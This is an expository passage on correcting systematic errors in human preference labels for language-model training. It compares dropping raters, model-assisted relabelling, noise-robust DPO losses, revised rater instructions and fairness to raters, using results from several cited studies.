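Dropping raters who consistently misread an instruction would remove the distortion completely, but it would also discard their correct labels. That loss can be large when the misreading affects few comparisons. If a rater misses an exception that applies to one comparison in twenty, dropping 1,000 of their labels discards about 950 correct ones. Relabelling the other 50 would cost $100 to $250 at the prices in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *PORT* (2026), which proposes a training method that reweights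 individual tokens, similarly criticizes filters that discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens cause the problem.

Dropping a rater's labels also does more damage when that rater supplied most of the data of a particular kind. If a reversed rater labelled 80% of the Portuguese conversations, dropping those labels would remove most of the Portuguese data, while flipping them would keep it.

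### Letting other models correct the labels

Relabelling by people is expensive, so researchers have tried using preference models to decide which labels to change. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, a measure of how far trained models favour the chosen response, made a preference model worse. Flipping the labels on those pairs made it better. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a preference model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels that the model contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. Language models trained on the revised labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

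These gains suggest that the flips corrected more labels than they made wrong. But a preference model trained on the whole dataset learns to judge the way most raters did. If seven in ten raters judge responses by length, the model's predictions will tend to differ from the other three raters' labels, and the developer will replace correct labels with wrong ones.

#### Source-Aware Cleaning

Yeh and colleagues instead used eight outside preference models in Source-Aware Cleaning, a method based on their audit of Anthropic's data. They flipped the 7% of labels that none of the models supported, since many were plain mistakes. They removed the harmlessness comparisons where one to three models supported the label, about 8% of the dataset, since both responses were often bad. They kept everything else, including labels that may reflect honest disagreement.

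They compared this with ten other ways of cleaning the data, training Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version. GPT-4o then judged answers to 100 prompts. The model trained with Source-Aware Cleaning won or tied against the one trained on the original data 77% of the time, the best result of the eleven. A separate preference model scored answers to the full test set, with these results for some of the versions:

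| Treatment of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Flip every label that three models or fewer support | 7.40 |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | 7.32 |
| Remove every label that one chosen model contradicts | 7.22 |
| Remove every label that three models or fewer support | 7.14 |
| Flip only the labels that no model supports | 6.00 |
| Flip the weakest 10%, according to models trained on the same data | 5.41 |
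| No cleaning | 5.30 |

A cruder rule did slightly better by this measure, so matching each treatment to a source of error may have contributed little to the gain. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the test set, and the cleaned version may be easier to predict.

A more basic objection is that cleaning labels with other models imports those models' preferences. At least five of the eight models had learned partly from Anthropic's data, so they may share some of its raters' habits. The judges were also AI models, so higher scores could mean that the labels had become more accurate, or only that they had moved closer to such models' preferences. The audit had also found honest disagreement among the labels that no model supported, so some of the flips probably overrode it.

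Yeh and colleagues suggest a safer use of the same signal. Raters would recheck any label that all the models reject, so a person would decide whether to change it.

#### Human and AI curation together

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people still add something. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after two stages of checking. In the first stage, human raters verified a small set, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The researchers repeatedly searched for pairs similar to those their preference model got wrong. The second stage automatically kept pairs whose labels agreed with models from the first.

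The researchers tested parts of the process in a single round. Letting language models filter the data without human examples improved the preference model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with giving them none. The benefit of AI checking therefore depended on reliable human labels to imitate, so if the people who verify the first set misread the instructions, their errors would spread to millions of pairs.

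They also reversed the labels on pairs from the discarded 14 million and added these pairs to the training data. Their best model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were apparently wrong consistently enough to be useful when reversed, although nobody traced them to particular raters.

#### Checking labels on subjective questions

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tested a check meant to flag wrong labels without rejecting unusual but reasonable opinions. They put a text and its human label among the worked examples in a prompt, then asked a language model to label the same text. They accepted the human label if the model repeated it. If the model gave a different label, they treated the human label as suspect and the model's label as a possible correction.

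Six student researchers reviewed GPT-4o's decisions to accept or reject labels for the emotions expressed in tweets. They found 42 of the 60 accepted labels reasonable, compared with 12 of the 39 rejected ones, and preferred the model's alternative in 31 of the 39 rejected cases. The check clearly helped identify unreasonable labels, but nearly a third of those it rejected were reasonable.

Training on the corrected labels barely helped. Correcting labels throughout the data raised a small model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.689 to 0.692, but correcting only the training labels lowered it to 0.680. Chochlakis and colleagues recommend showing a rejected item to the original rater again later instead of always accepting the model's answer.

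### Training with a loss that allows for errors

A developer can also leave the labels as they are and change the training, though sometimes ordinary training is enough. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, ordinary preference training keeps its error near zero despite randomly flipped labels if the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough of them. The amount of data needed rises sharply when the examples are less distinct or a larger share of the labels is flipped.

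Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for random flips. Let L be the ordinary loss on a stored pair, L′ the loss with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped, and ε the share of flipped labels. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

In the first example of a preference model's loss, L was 0.31 and L′ was 1.31. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it was flipped at random. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the loss on clean data. *Label smoothing*, an older technique, uses (1 − ε)L + εL′ instead. It discourages extreme scores but does not cancel the effect of the flips.

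The correction works well when its assumption holds. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. With the correction, its reviews scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive sentiment, as high as with clean data. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. On Anthropic's data, where nobody knows the flip rate, they tried four possible rates and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out labels. That procedure can't reveal a misreading that also affects the held-out labels.

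#### What the correction does to patterned errors

When one comparison has many labels, the corrected loss has the same effect as replacing P, the share of labels that favour A, with (P − ε) / (1 − 2ε). This moves P further from one half, whether it starts above or below. The table applies the correction to a comparison in which A is slightly more accurate, with a true gap of 0.4.

| Source of errors | Learned gap, ordinary loss | Learned gap, corrected for 20% flips |
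|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 20% judge length, and A is much shorter | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 20% judge length, and A is much longer | 0.71 | 1.28 |

The correction restores the right gap for random flips but enlarges both errors caused by judging length. If the developer overestimates ε, for example by assuming that 30% of labels are flipped when only 10% are, the corrected loss on a clear comparison keeps falling as the gap grows, so training has no natural stopping point.

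In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) found a pattern consistent with this calculation. They trained Llama-2-7B on data artificially biased towards longer responses and measured its answers to 150 prompts.

| Method | Average length, 30% biased | Average length, 50% biased | Wins against the starting model, 30% biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 407 tokens | 418 tokens | 36% |
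| Correction for random flips | 450 tokens | 472 tokens | 57% |
| Label smoothing | 366 tokens | 361 tokens | 34% |
| Their own method | 363 tokens | 352 tokens | 49% |

The random-flip correction produced the longest answers. It also won most often, but GPT-4 was the judge and may itself have favoured longer answers.

Afzali and colleagues' method needs a small set of examples for each suspected bias. The model first learns to show the bias only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The main training then gives less weight to pairs that the bias already explains. Afzali and colleagues accept that a developer must know or suspect a bias before collecting examples of it. If raters chose longer answers because those answers were more complete, the method would penalise a legitimate preference.

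Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using features such as the responses' average length and the difference between their lengths. They simulated flips that depended on the content of UltraFeedback pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and a worse-than-guessing 47.7% for the random-flip correction.

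This result applies better to raters who struggle with certain material than to raters who judge by length. The features record how much the two responses differ in length but not which is longer, so the method can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths are very different, but not that the errors favour the longer response.

### Rewriting the instructions

When many raters make the same mistake, correcting each one leaves the cause in place for new hires. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) revised its instructions over several pilot rounds. Three experts judged whether each response to a prompt with an image was correct. In the pilots, some had flagged trivial or unanswerable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

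The new instructions told raters to look for omissions as well as errors and to count only major ones. They also described what counts as a major error in reading an image, reasoning and factual knowledge. Unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and agreement on which response was better rose from 0.63 to 0.75. If the three experts were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the increase in agreement on correctness would mean each expert's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

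Agreement would also rise if the new wording led everyone to the same wrong reading, or if the experts had gained practice. Yasunaga and colleagues had no comparison group using the old instructions. A developer can separate these explanations by randomly assigning raters to the old or new instructions and comparing both groups' answers with those of the people who wrote the rule.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured the value of better guidance by evaluating the preference model trained on the resulting labels. They had the same raters label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

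| What raters had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each comparison | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points without any intervention, so the first gain may not be real. The full protocol made a clear difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its written rules from that of its tools. Raters who judge how confident an answer sounds because they can't check its facts may need a search engine more than clearer instructions.

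The answer options may need rewriting too. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding "both are bad", so that raters don't have to invent a reason for choosing between two harmful responses. Changing the options makes earlier labels harder to interpret, so a developer should have raters redo a sample of old comparisons before mixing the old and new labels.

### Fairness to raters and to minority views

A developer correcting labels can mistake an unusual opinion for an error. The model checks in *Humans Hallucinate Too* accepted different raters' labels at similar rates, which is encouraging. But the models did worse on a dataset of reclaimed LGBTQ slurs when they had to judge harm assuming the author belonged to the group. Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in sensitive settings. Developers should change a label only when they can point to words in the instructions that rule it out.

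Keeping the original label beside the corrected one also limits the damage from a mistaken correction. If the developer records the reason for each change, its date and the version of the instructions in force, a later team can undo the change or train with and without it. This adds only a few columns to the file.

Raters can also lose pay or work over instructions they did not write. Suppose the seven raters whom a trainer misled each judge 1,000 comparisons, at three minutes apiece. Together they have done 350 hours of work as they were taught, and withholding their pay would make them bear the cost of the trainer's mistake. A company worried that paying for useless labels rewards careless reading can pay for the completed work and require raters to pass a test after the clarification before they get new assignments.

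Accurate raters need protection as well, because even a good test will sometimes flag them by mistake. Before losing work, a flagged rater should be able to see the disputed comparisons and the sentence they are said to have misread, and to appeal to someone who did not make the finding. Their objections may also expose faulty tests. Three raters who are each right 90% of the time would all miss a sound test comparison only once in a thousand. If they all miss the same one, the developer should check the answer key first.
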